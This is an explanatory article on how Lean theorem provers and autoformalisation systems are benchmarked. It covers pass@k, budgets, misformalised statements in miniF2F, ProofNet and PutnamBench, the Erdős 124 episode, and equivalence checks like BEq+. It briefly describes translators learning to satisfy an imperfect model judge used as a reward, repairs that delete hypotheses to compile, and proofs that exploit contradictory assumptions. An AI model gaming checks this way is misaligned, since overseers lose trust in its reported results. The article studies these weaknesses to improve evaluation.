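Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests Lean's proof checkers against each other, has made it easier to find their remaining bugs. In November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of the same program. Lean's official kernel and another checker, nanoda, rejected all 97 of the site's invalid proofs, but those tests include only known kinds of error.

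### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the share of problems solved within k attempts. For a single problem, it can be defined as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds.

The obvious way to measure this is to make k attempts and see whether any passes. But the result for each problem is then either 0 or 1, and it can change from one test to the next. Researchers get a steadier estimate by making a larger number of attempts, n, and counting the c correct ones. The standard formula, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is

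pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures.

If a prover makes 10 attempts at a problem and 2 of them pass, its estimated pass@3 is the fraction of possible sets of 3 attempts that contain at least one success. There are 120 possible sets, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 64/120, or about 53%. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all the problems.

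Calculating pass@k directly from the observed success rate gives too low a figure on average. With the observed rate of 20%, the chance of three failures in a row would be 0.8³, or 51.2%, which gives a pass@3 of 48.8%. The error is easier to see with two attempts by a prover that succeeds half the time, whose true pass@2 is 75%. The standard formula gives 100% if either attempt passes and 0% if neither does, which averages to the correct 75%. Calculating from the observed rate gives 0%, 75% or 100% for zero, one or two successes, which averages to 62.5%, because this method can in effect draw the same failed attempt twice. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found that some of this error remains even when the number of attempts, n, is more than five times k.

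The pass@k metric comes from computer programming, where a user given 100 programs, only one of them correct, has to work out which one it is. In theorem proving the kernel does this automatically, so generating many proofs and keeping any that pass is a perfectly good method, as Jason Rute points out in the discussion that Xue started. A model with a high pass@k is therefore useful to a mathematician who can run k attempts.

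The choice of k can still reverse a ranking. If one prover always solves the same 40% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, they score 40% and 10% with one attempt. With five attempts, the second scores 41%, and with 32 it scores 97%, while the first stays at 40%. The first is more reliable on the problems it can solve, but the second can eventually solve a wider range.

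### When one attempt contains thousands

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) emphasises that the formula assumes independent attempts. That was reasonable when an attempt was a single output from a language model. Many provers now work in an agent loop, where they write part of a proof, run Lean, read the errors and try again. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the formula doesn't apply to the steps inside a run.

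Logical Intelligence reports that it launched its prover Aleph once per problem in each of the runs in which Aleph completed PutnamBench. A successful proof took between 4 and 37,061 calls to Lean, with an average of 2,538. The number of attempts therefore depends on whether one counts launches or Lean checks, because a problem solved in one launch, or in a few if it needed another run, could involve thousands of checks.

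Some researchers extend the notation, writing pass@64*1000 for 64 independent runs with 1,000 model calls each. Rute wasn't sure whether the second number was an average, and Zhu thought it was a maximum. Others report only the number of runs. Rute notes that Aleph and another prover, Hilbert, use similar methods and are both expensive, yet their values of n on the PutnamBench leaderboard differ vastly. Counting every model call doesn't make results fully comparable, because one call may produce a few lines of text and another many pages of reasoning.

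A spending limit avoids the question of what counts as an attempt, but the score then depends on the limit. By November 30, 2025, Aleph had solved 500 of what were then 660 problems, and Logical Intelligence had spent at most $103 on any of them. By January 6, 2026, it had solved 668 of 672, with a maximum of $1,012, according to Logical Intelligence. To finish the set, the company reran problems that had failed under a $100 limit with limits of $300 and then $1,000, and gave the last few another $500. It also corrected 28 formal statements, which may explain some of the gain. Even so, Aleph's score means little unless the spending limit is reported with it. Equal limits also don't make a comparison between companies fair, because a dollar buys them different amounts of computing.

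A prover's score can also depend on the time limit. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of that year's competition and the other four in the following days. Its score is 67% if the deadline is the end of the competition, and 100% if those extra days are allowed. A company can also solve more problems before a deadline by running its prover on more computers at once.

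These limits can't be converted into one another. If one prover solved a problem in 64 attempts, we still don't know whether another would have solved it for $100 or within three hours. The best way to compare two provers would be to run both on the same statements with the same hardware and budget, and show how many problems each had solved as the budget grew.

Benchmark results rarely allow this. Nobody keeps official scores for miniF2F, as Rute observes in Bowler's *Lean-based advanced mathematics benchmark* (2025), another discussion on the Lean chat server. Papers use different corrected versions of its problems and different amounts of computing power. PutnamBench has a central leaderboard and asks for a paper explaining the method, but it still lists provers with very different computing budgets together. A gap of a few percentage points between two provers may be due to budget alone.

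### All or nothing

Students who take the Putnam can earn up to 120 points on 12 problems, but a formal benchmark records only whether each proof passes. In the 1988 problem, the main idea is the choice of x, y and z. A prover that finds them but misspells a tactic gets the same score as one that submits an empty file. The rule is harsher for long proofs. AxiomProver's solution to Problem A1 from 2025 has 652 lines and 23 theorems, and leaving one necessary theorem unproved would have reduced its score to zero.

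This makes low scores hard to interpret, because a prover might fail without making any progress or run out of time with one routine lemma left.

One benefit of this strictness is that a formal test checks every step, and no grader has to decide how serious a gap is. Tests with ordinary-language questions often check only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong.

Rechecking a proof also takes little time. By Lean Kernel Arena's estimates, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes to recheck the whole of Mathlib, nanoda needs 16 minutes, and the fastest checker needs about one minute. A single contest proof is far smaller. When Lean's developers fix a kernel bug, anyone who has the old proofs can recheck them with the repaired version and withdraw any that fail. Outsiders can do this only if the proofs are public. Lean Eval normally publishes accepted proofs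 two months later, but it lets submitters keep theirs private.

An accepted file gives little idea of how the prover found the proof. The proof could be the model's first attempt or the result of 37,000 calls to Lean. The model might have worked out the argument or seen a solution in training. Joseph Myers, another participant in Xue's discussion, suggests running a prover many times on the same problem, without letting it learn from earlier runs, and comparing the methods it finds and the time it takes. Mechanical checking makes this practical because nobody has to read hundreds of proofs to find the valid ones. Myers adds that the problems must be hard enough to allow interestingly different solutions, and he thinks most of miniF2F is probably too easy.

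## Whether the formal statement matches the original problem

A proof can pass every check and still prove the wrong theorem, because the kernel can't detect a mistake in the formal statement. *Formal Conjectures* uses the term misformalisation for a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended mathematics. For example, the ProofNet exercise about a group with 312 elements lets the prover choose a prime that doesn't divide 312.

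Some misformalisations come from the original problem, which may leave out a condition that experts take for granted or may be wrong. But most are translation errors. *Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 misformalisations that its maintainers had fixed, and in at least 83% of them the original problem was clear but the Lean version didn't match it.

### How a translation goes wrong

Leaving out an assumption is an easy mistake, though not always a serious one. Exercise 3.8 in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook concerns a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V to another space W. It asks for a subspace U of V that T maps onto its whole range and that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T, the set of vectors T sends to zero. ProofNet's version doesn't require V to be finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use this as their main example of a missing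 hypothesis and state that the theorem fails without that assumption.

ProofNet's theorem holds in any vector space, so it is a little more general than Axler's. A basis of the null space can be extended to a basis of V, and the added vectors span a suitable U. In infinite dimensions this step needs the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. A prover that proves ProofNet's theorem has therefore also proved Axler's exercise.

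The formal statement of a miniF2F problem about cube roots is missing an assumption that matters. The problem is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 for a real number r with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3. Cubing the given equation yields r + 1/r = 18, and cubing again yields 5778. On paper, there is no need to state that r is positive, because a negative r has a negative cube root, which would make the left side of the given equation negative.

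Mathlib, however, defines fractional powers of negative numbers through the complex numbers, so −8 to the power 1/3 is 1, not the −2 a school pupil would expect. Some negative r therefore satisfies the first equation in Lean, and for that r the sum r³ + 1/r³ is negative. This makes the theorem false, and Ospanov and colleagues proved a counterexample in Lean. Adding the assumption that r is at least zero fixes the theorem.

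Translators also drop parts of questions. Problem 6 from the 1983 IMO takes a triangle with sides a, b and c and asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

Several copies of miniF2F contain only the inequality from a problem that also asks when equality occurs, so a prover gets full credit for an answer that would lose a contestant marks. Problem 6 from the 1981 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the value of f(4, 1981), for a function f defined by three rules. The miniF2F version covers only the formula for getting f(4, y + 1) from f(4, y), which is a step towards the answer.

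Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. An early CombiBench statement concerned an infinite word made of two letters that repeats with minimal period N. To express "minimal", the translator assumed that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and under Mathlib's definition it is a period of every word, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. A prover could therefore derive a contradiction in a few lines and prove the statement without doing any combinatorics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print such a proof and note that a later version of CombiBench corrected the statement.

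The hardest errors to see come from Lean's arithmetic. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers. Division by zero must also return a value, and Lean defines 2/0 as 0. These conventions are harmless when a statement rules out such cases, but translators often forget to rule them out.

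FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 problems, has one about two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. The Lean version asks for a proof that M is strictly contained in N:

```lean
theorem m_inside_n :
    {x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
    {x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4*b + 5} := by
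  sorry
```

It looks right, but Lean works out `b^2 - 4*b` first, and for b below 4 the result is cut off at zero.

| b | b² − 4b + 5 on paper | The same expression in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In Lean, N no longer contains 1 or 2, but M still contains 2. So N is strictly contained in M, the reverse of what the prover has to show.

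Division causes similar trouble. A textbook might state that x · (1/x) = 1 for real numbers and expect readers to exclude zero, but Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the case x = 0 gives 0 = 1. Division of natural numbers also rounds down. In one problem, the goal is to find the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. In the Lean version, 1/2 rounds down to 0 and so does n/9 for every n below 9, so the answer becomes 9.

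If the original problem contains an error, an accurate translation will reproduce it. A problem in ProverBench gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, but the formula has x and u swapped. For n = 1 it gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, which makes the left side of the equation 28 and the right side 40.

### What the 2026 audit counted

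To find out how common such faults are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks and reported the results in June 2026. The checks are Lean programs that search each statement for risky patterns. When one finds a subtraction a − b on natural numbers, for instance, it tries to prove from the statement's assumptions that b is no larger than a, and issues a warning if it can't.

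Other checks look for outright failures by testing small values for a counterexample, trying to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, and searching for axioms that a prover could simply cite. Any failure they find counts as a certified fault because a machine can check the evidence.

| Benchmark | Versions checked | Statements, counting every version | Warnings and faults | Certified faults |
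|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading the counts as error rates. Finding 4,833 warnings across 10,318 statements does not mean that nearly half of the statements are faulty. The same miniF2F problem can appear in the table in seven versions, two of which contain identical statements and differ only in how they divide the problems into sets. One statement can also set off several warnings, which is why ProverBench has more warnings than problems.

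Many warnings are false alarms. A checker may fail to prove that a denominator is non-zero because the condition is inside a definition that the checker doesn't examine. Ammanamanchi and colleagues reviewed 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 pointed to real problems. That proportion may not hold for the other benchmarks, because their statements are written differently.

The certified faults are firmer evidence, but exactly half of the 398 are axiom flags from one benchmark, ProverBench. The automatic checks also miss many errors. For example, they cannot detect that a Lean statement omits the part of an IMO problem about when equality occurs, because the statement is sound without it. The five benchmarks did not include PutnamBench.

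To look for errors in meaning, the team gave language models 92 pairs of informal and formal statements, most of them chosen because people had already found errors in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 87% of the labeled errors, but only 30% of its flags were correct. It is therefore useful for choosing which statements a person should read first, but not for deciding whether a statement is correct.

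Newer models have found errors that experts missed. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematicians with Lean experience spent ten months translating 50 main theorems from this leading journal by hand. The team reviewed every statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one inequality fails when a quantity equals 1, because its logarithm is then zero. The team fixed all of these problems before releasing the dataset. Older benchmarks probably still contain undiscovered errors, since their makers worked faster and with less help than this careful group, which still got 11 of 50 wrong.

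### Errors that lower scores and errors that raise them

A false statement can't be proved, so it counts as a failure for every prover. Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured this by picking 20 statements with certified faults from four collections and correcting them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the faulty versions, but they solved three and two of the corrected ones, respectively. The sample is small and was chosen for its faults, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size across a whole benchmark.

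Ospanov and colleagues found 16 unprovable statements in the version of miniF2F they examined, 13 of them in the 244-problem test set. A prover could therefore find valid proofs for at most 231 of the test problems in that version, or 94.7%. *Formal Conjectures* notes that provers now routinely exceed 99% on miniF2F, so those results must come from versions with most of the false statements repaired or removed.

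Statements that are too easy have the opposite effect, and miniF2F had more of them. In one problem, the task is to find x given that √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) = 9. The answer is 72, but the formal version required only a proof that 9 = √(x + 9), leaving out the last step of solving for x. Ospanov and colleagues classed 85 of the 244 test statements as simplified, including 45 as excessively simplified.

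Their repaired benchmark, miniF2F-v2, changes more than 300 of the 488 statements and comes in two forms. In the simplified form, v2s, the formal and informal versions match, but they still give the answer where the old formal statement did. The competition form, v2c, restores the original contest questions, so the prover has to find the answer itself or, in multiple-choice problems, choose among the options. The team tested five provers on the old and new test sets, with 32 attempts per problem.

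| Prover | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Every prover scored lower on the repaired statements, so on balance the old errors had inflated their scores. Scores dropped further from v2s to v2c because v2c is a harder task.

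After the formal statements were corrected, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved five of the 13 test problems that had been unprovable, but it solved ten fewer of the excessively simplified problems and seven fewer of the mildly simplified ones. The net loss of 12 problems accounts for almost all of its drop from 73.4% to 68.1%. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of error could produce a plausible score even if the results for many individual problems were wrong.

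ProofNet also has a repaired version, ProofNet#, which Auguste Poiroux and colleagues corrected by hand. It restores conditions that were missing from the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that provers scored lower on the repaired statements, as they had on miniF2F-v2.

Corrected versions of a benchmark need checking too. Ospanov and colleagues wrote a Lean proof for every statement in miniF2F-v2, which should rule out false statements. Yet the 2026 audit lists eight certified faults in each form of miniF2F-v2, including three counterexamples. A statement with a valid proof can't also have a valid counterexample, so either the two teams examined different releases or one of them made a mistake.

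### Finding errors by trying to prove the statements

PutnamBench's makers had a second person check each translation, but readers found errors within an hour of the announcement in July 2024. Some came from a Lean feature that silently declares undeclared names. The feature is convenient for writing proofs, but it means a typo can turn a statement into one about an arbitrary new object, and the file still compiles. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise benchmark makers to switch the feature off.

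Another fault was in the problem about the area of a triangle, where the team had used Mathlib's general notion of volume to express area. In the launch discussion started by Tsoukalas and colleagues, Eric Wieser pointed out that the problem was set in three-dimensional space, where a flat triangle has no volume, so every area in it was zero. Joseph Myers said more generally that it is hard to be confident a formal statement is correct without also formalising a solution.

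The PutnamBench team published its statements without proofs, so for two years the statements were tested mostly when provers attempted them. While completing the benchmark in 2026, Aleph had both the Lean statement and the English problem, and in 28 cases it found that they didn't match and proposed a correction. People at Logical Intelligence checked each change, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28. These corrections affected about 4% of the 672 problems, even though volunteers had been correcting the benchmark since its release.

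*Formal Conjectures* deliberately uses the same method. Its maintainers regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on the whole collection to try to prove or disprove each statement. When it succeeds on a supposedly open problem, the cause is usually a misformalisation. The maintainers also write small test theorems about new definitions, such as a check that a definition gives the expected result in a simple case. Browning and colleagues report that the maintainers had merged 511 corrections by October 2, 2026.

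This method catches some errors better than others. A false statement eventually attracts attention because nobody can prove it, and a research problem solved in minutes looks suspicious. But when the formal version of a contest problem is somewhat easier than the original, the prover solves it, the checker accepts the proof, and nobody has a reason to suspect an error unless they compare the two versions.

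### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of a statement in *Formal Conjectures*. The statement formalized a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been listed as open for almost thirty years. The proof was correct, but it soon turned out that the problem had two versions and Aristotle had proved the easy one.

Both versions start with a few different whole numbers, each at least 3, called bases. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, they add up to exactly 1, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The powers of all the bases form a list, and the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different entries from this list.

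In the easy version, the list includes the zeroth power of each base, which is 1, so for 3, 4 and 7 it begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. In the harder version, which Erdős and three colleagues published in 1996, the powers start later, for example at 3, 4 and 7. It also requires the bases to have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

Including the 1s makes the problem much easier because a known result, Brown's criterion, then applies. If a list in increasing order begins with 1, and no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of different entries. For any entry m greater than 1 and each base d, the powers of d below m add up to at least (m − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over all the bases gives at least m − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So m exceeds the sum of the earlier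 entries by at most 1, which proves the easy version. Without the 1s, the list for 3, 4 and 7 starts at 3, so the criterion doesn't apply.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, explained the difference between the two versions in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion begun by Nguyễn (2025). He said that the easy version was about as hard as a contest problem and that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and that nobody had noticed until Aristotle found its proof.

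According to Bloom, Erdős did ask the easy version, in two obscure problem collections from 1997, although he may have miswritten the one he had in mind. The Lean statement followed its source, which was probably wrong, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues aren't quite right to call this a misformalisation. The statement also contained a separate translation error, an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now gives the two versions as separate theorems and credits Aristotle with the easier one.

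Catching the problem took someone who knew the 1996 paper and could judge which question was worth asking. A careful comparison of the Lean statement with the 1997 text would not have revealed it.

### Copies that drift apart

A correct formal statement can still go out of date, and updating it for a newer release of Lean or Mathlib can make the problem easier or harder.

An exercise in Rudin's analysis textbook concerns perfect sets, which are closed sets with no isolated points. When ProofNet's annotators translated it, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, so they spelled out the conditions. Mathlib has since added the definition `Perfect` and theorems about it, and ProofNet# uses that definition. The two statements are mathematically equivalent, but a prover working on the older one must prove that equivalence before it can use any of those theorems.

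miniF2F has changed hands so often that there is no single current version. Besides the original and miniF2F-v2, researchers use a copy from the makers of a prover called Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a Lean 4 translation by Kaiyu Yang, and others from Harmonic and the Kimina team. AlphaProof has its own, a fork of the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues with many statements strengthened to match the English. In the discussion that Bowler started, Jason Rute observed that some of these copies correct only the false statements, while others also correct the trivially true ones. The first kind of correction can only raise a prover's score, and the second tends to lower it.

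No copy is stricter than the others on every problem. For the 1983 IMO problem, Harmonic's version includes the question of when equality occurs, which several others leave out. Another problem defines a new operation by a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for 2 ∗ 6. Most copies define the operation and leave the prover to apply it, but Harmonic's version just states that 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

Papers often don't say which copy they used, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain. The choice can affect a score more than the difference between two provers does. With the same number of attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scores 73.4% on the original test set and Goedel-V2 scores 72.5% on the competition form of miniF2F-v2. Those two figures alone would put DeepSeek's prover slightly ahead, but Goedel-V2 scores six to nine points higher when both are tested on the same copy.

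## Translating mathematics into formal statements

People have already translated the problems in miniF2F and PutnamBench into a formal language before a prover attempts them. Azerbayev and colleagues built ProofNet largely to test whether a machine can do this translation, called statement autoformalisation. The skill differs from proving, since a system might correctly state a theorem it cannot prove, and a prover can work from a formal statement without seeing the original exercise.

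### One exercise, step by step

In Exercise 6.16 of Axler's linear algebra textbook, the student must prove that a subspace U of a space V satisfies U⊥ = {0} if and only if U = V. The orthogonal complement U⊥ is the set of vectors in V that are perpendicular to every vector in U. For example, if V is a plane and U is a line through the origin, U⊥ is the perpendicular line through the origin.

The translator first chooses a type for each object. V must be a vector space with an inner product, an operation like the dot product, because "perpendicular" has no meaning without one. The exercise doesn't mention an inner product because the whole chapter is about them. Mathlib defines inner products only over the real and complex numbers, so the scalars must be real or complex.

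The translator then finds the library's name for each concept. In Mathlib, a subspace is a `Submodule`, which is a more general notion. The subspace that contains only zero is `⊥`, and the whole space is `⊤`. Textbooks use ⊥ to mark the orthogonal complement, which is `U.orthogonal` in Lean, so copying the symbol would be a mistake.

Then the translator writes the hypotheses, including any that the author took for granted. Let V be the space of infinite sequences whose squares have a finite sum, and let U contain the sequences with only finitely many non-zero entries. Only the zero sequence is perpendicular to all of U, yet U is not the whole of V. The exercise is therefore false in infinite dimensions, and the formal statement has to rule them out. The conclusion is the easy part:

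```lean
theorem orthogonal_trivial {K V : Type*} [RCLike K]
    [NormedAddCommGroup V] [InnerProductSpace K V]
    [FiniteDimensional K V] (U : Submodule K V) :
    U.orthogonal = ⊥ ↔ U = ⊤ := by
  sorry
```

Azerbayev and colleagues gave this exercise to Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Codex used three wrong names, which are easy to fix, but it also left out the inner product and allowed any field of scalars. The reference statement printed beside Codex's attempt includes the inner product but omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. The theorem is false without that condition, although leaving it out did no harm in Axler's exercise 3.8.

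### Compiling, and looking like the reference

In 2023, Codex correctly translated 13.4% of ProofNet's exercises into Lean after seeing 12 worked examples. It translated 62.3% correctly from Lean to English. Only 23.7% of its Lean statements compiled, and roughly half of those were correct, so writing valid Lean was a large part of the difficulty. When Azerbayev and colleagues then showed Codex four Mathlib statements similar to its first attempt, the share that compiled rose to 45.2%, but accuracy rose only to 16.1%.

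A correct translation must compile, which is easy to check. Lean catches misspelled names and operations applied to the wrong kind of object. But `2 + 2 = 4` also compiles, whichever exercise it is supposed to translate. *Sage* (2026) warns that repairing translations with compiler errors alone favours code that compiles over code that keeps the meaning. For example, a repair can remove an error by deleting the hypothesis that caused it.

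Another cheap method is to compare the translation with a reference text. BLEU, a score from ordinary machine translation, counts the short sequences of words that two texts share. Consider three translations of the claim that different natural numbers have different squares:

```lean
∀ a b : ℕ, a ^ 2 = b ^ 2 → a = b
Function.Injective (fun n : ℕ => n ^ 2)
Function.Injective (fun n : ℤ => n ^ 2)
```

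The first two lines are both correct, because a function is injective when it never gives the same output for two different inputs, but they have almost no text in common. The last line differs from the middle one by a single character, but it covers all integers and is false, since 2 and −2 have the same square. With the middle line as the reference, the false translation would get a higher BLEU score than the correct one. BLEU was misleading in practice too, since Codex's score fell from 25.1 to 14.8 when the extra Mathlib statements improved its accuracy.

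### Human and machine judges

Azerbayev and colleagues relied on a human expert to decide which translations were correct. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* that this is still the most reliable method. They judged every translation twice to catch their own mistakes. Checking by hand is slow, which limits how many systems anyone can test.

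Experts also make mistakes when they write reference formalizations. Poiroux and colleagues found errors in 118 of ProofNet's 371 Lean 4 statements, or 31.8%. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors in 38.5% of ProofNet's statements and 16.4% of miniF2F's. The gap between the two ProofNet figures suggests that even careful readers disagree about what counts as an error.

A language model can judge far more translations than a person can, and it doesn't need a reference translation. *FormalEvolve* (2026) prints the full instructions for CriticLean, a model trained for this task. CriticLean lists the variables, types and conclusion of the English problem, extracts the same parts from the Lean statement, and compares them. The judge in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) also receives Mathlib's definition of every name in the statement, with instructions to interpret each term by its definition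 and "not by how its name sounds". That should help with cases like the cube root in miniF2F, which has a surprising value for negative numbers in Lean.

Nobody can mechanically check a model's verdict on a translation. This matters most when developers use the verdict as a training reward, because the translator then learns to produce whatever the judging model accepts, including translations it accepts by mistake. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that an overly strict judge also does harm, by penalizing a translator for wording things differently.

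### Proving that two translations agree

If a trusted reference exists, the proof assistant can help check a new translation against it, using proofs that each statement implies the other. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu et al., 2025) introduced a test of this kind called BEq, in which a language model searches for the two proofs using a limited set of tactics. On 200 pairs of statements labeled by experts, BEq agreed with the experts 90.5% of the time and never accepted a pair they had rejected.

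Poiroux and colleagues replaced the language model with a fixed list of tactics. Their version, BEq+, runs on an ordinary processor. To test whether statement B follows from statement A, it gives Lean A as an established theorem and makes up to three attempts to prove B:

1. It runs `exact?`, which searches for a theorem that proves the goal directly. This counts only if the proof uses A.
2. It matches B's conclusion against A's with `apply`, or with `convert`, which tolerates small differences. Four automatic tactics (`tauto`, `simp_all_arith!`, `noncomm_ring` and `exact?`) then have to prove whatever is left, such as A's assumptions.
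3. It uses A to establish A's own conclusion under B's assumptions, with the same four tactics filling the gaps. It then tries to get from there to B by simplification or library search.

BEq+ needs only one success here, then swaps A and B and repeats the procedure. The statements count as equivalent only if both directions succeed. A stricter version, BEq_L, stops after the first step.

To test how well BEq+ agrees with human judgement, Poiroux and colleagues assembled ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 machine translations of ProofNet exercises that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Of the translations BEq+ accepted, 98.0% were correct, but it accepted only 48.3% of the correct ones. BEq_L accepted no incorrect translations and 30.9% of the correct ones. BEq+ did worse on long statements, accepting 62.5% of correct translations when the reference was under 115 characters and 29.6%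 when it was over 165.

A test that misses half of the correct answers can still rank systems well if it misses a similar share for each. Poiroux and colleagues compared BEq+ scores with accuracy as judged by people for 65 combinations of model and method. The Pearson correlation was 0.974, and the Kendall correlation, which depends only on the ranking, was 0.872. Ignoring ties, BEq+ put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order as people did. For the share of statements that compile, the correlations were 0.655 and 0.560, which puts 78% of pairs in the same order.

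The table shows four of the models on ProofNet's test exercises.

| Model | Compiles | Correct, according to people | Passes BEq+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Llemma 34B | 84.2% | 28.3% | 14.7% |
| Llemma 7B | 88.6% | 29.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 45.1% | 23.4% |

GPT-4o ranks third on compilation rate but first on accuracy. BEq+ ranks all four models in the same order as the human graders do, but its score for GPT-4o is about half the model's true accuracy. BEq+ is therefore useful for comparing translators, but it gives a poor estimate of how often any one of them is right.

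### When the prover is too strong

It may seem that a better prover would fix this by finding the missing proofs. Without restrictions, it would ruin the test. Here is a valid Lean proof that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are equivalent, a pair that Li and colleagues use as their example:

```lean
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => by norm_num⟩
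```

Each half of the proof should derive one statement from the other, but the underscores show that both halves ignore their assumption. The first cites a Mathlib theorem about the square root of 2, and the second checks by calculation that 5 is prime. Any two provable statements are equivalent in this sense. Most benchmark theorems are true, so with an unlimited prover the test would only show that the translation was also true.

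BEq+ is weak enough to avoid most such cases, but not all. One exercise asks for a proof that if one ordinary integer divides another in the Gaussian integers (numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers), then it also divides it in the ordinary integers. A model's translation assumed that one integer divides another and concluded the same thing. Poiroux and colleagues report that BEq+ accepted this translation because its simplification tactic could prove each statement too easily.

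Li and colleagues solve this by fixing in advance which steps a proof may use to get from one statement to the other. It may rearrange the logic, rewrite with an equation or an "if and only if" from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement, for instance by dropping part of a conclusion. These steps must lead from each statement to the other. For example, a 1996 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem involves the average of 90 numbers. One translation adds the numbers and divides the total by 90, while another divides each number by 90 and adds the results. Two library equations about division and sums turn one into the other, without solving the olympiad problem.

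Their search program accepted no non-equivalent pairs among 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif and found 65.6% of the equivalent ones, compared with 61.8% for BEq+. These figures use labels the team revised, and most of the 102 changes came from reviewing pairs that its own programs had failed to accept. People made the final decisions, but choosing pairs this way tends to favour the new method. With the original labels, the new program found 51.4% and BEq+ found 48.8%. On 100 non-equivalent pairs picked or built to expose mistakes, BEq+ accepted 54 and the new program accepted none.

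The team also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs. When asked for the shortest proof that compiled, the model produced such proofs in both directions for 43 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. A separate program that audits the proofs rejected all 43. When told to derive one statement from the other, the model produced proofs that the audit accepted for 330 of 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%) and for none of the non-equivalent ones. A stronger prover can therefore find more of the correct translations without making the test easier to fool.

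None of this helps if the reference is wrong. ProofNet's original reference for Axler's exercise left out the assumption of finite dimension, so it would exactly match a translation with the same omission but not one that included the assumption.

### From textbook exercises to research

GPT-4o scored 45.1% on ProofNet when Poiroux and colleagues had it write 50 translations of each exercise, discarded those that didn't compile, and kept the one most similar to the rest. With a single translation per exercise, it scored 31.0%. For small open models, they found that the share of exercises with at least one translation passing BEq+ could rise from about 4% with one sample to 41% with a thousand, but their selection methods could not reliably identify a passing translation.

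Both the models and the tests have changed since GPT-4o came out in 2024. *ReForm* trains a model to check the meaning of its translation and correct it as it goes, and reports substantial gains on four benchmarks. ProofNet has become a less reliable test because some translation models have been trained on it. *Aria* (2025) flags the ProofNet score of a competing system, Kimina, for this reason.

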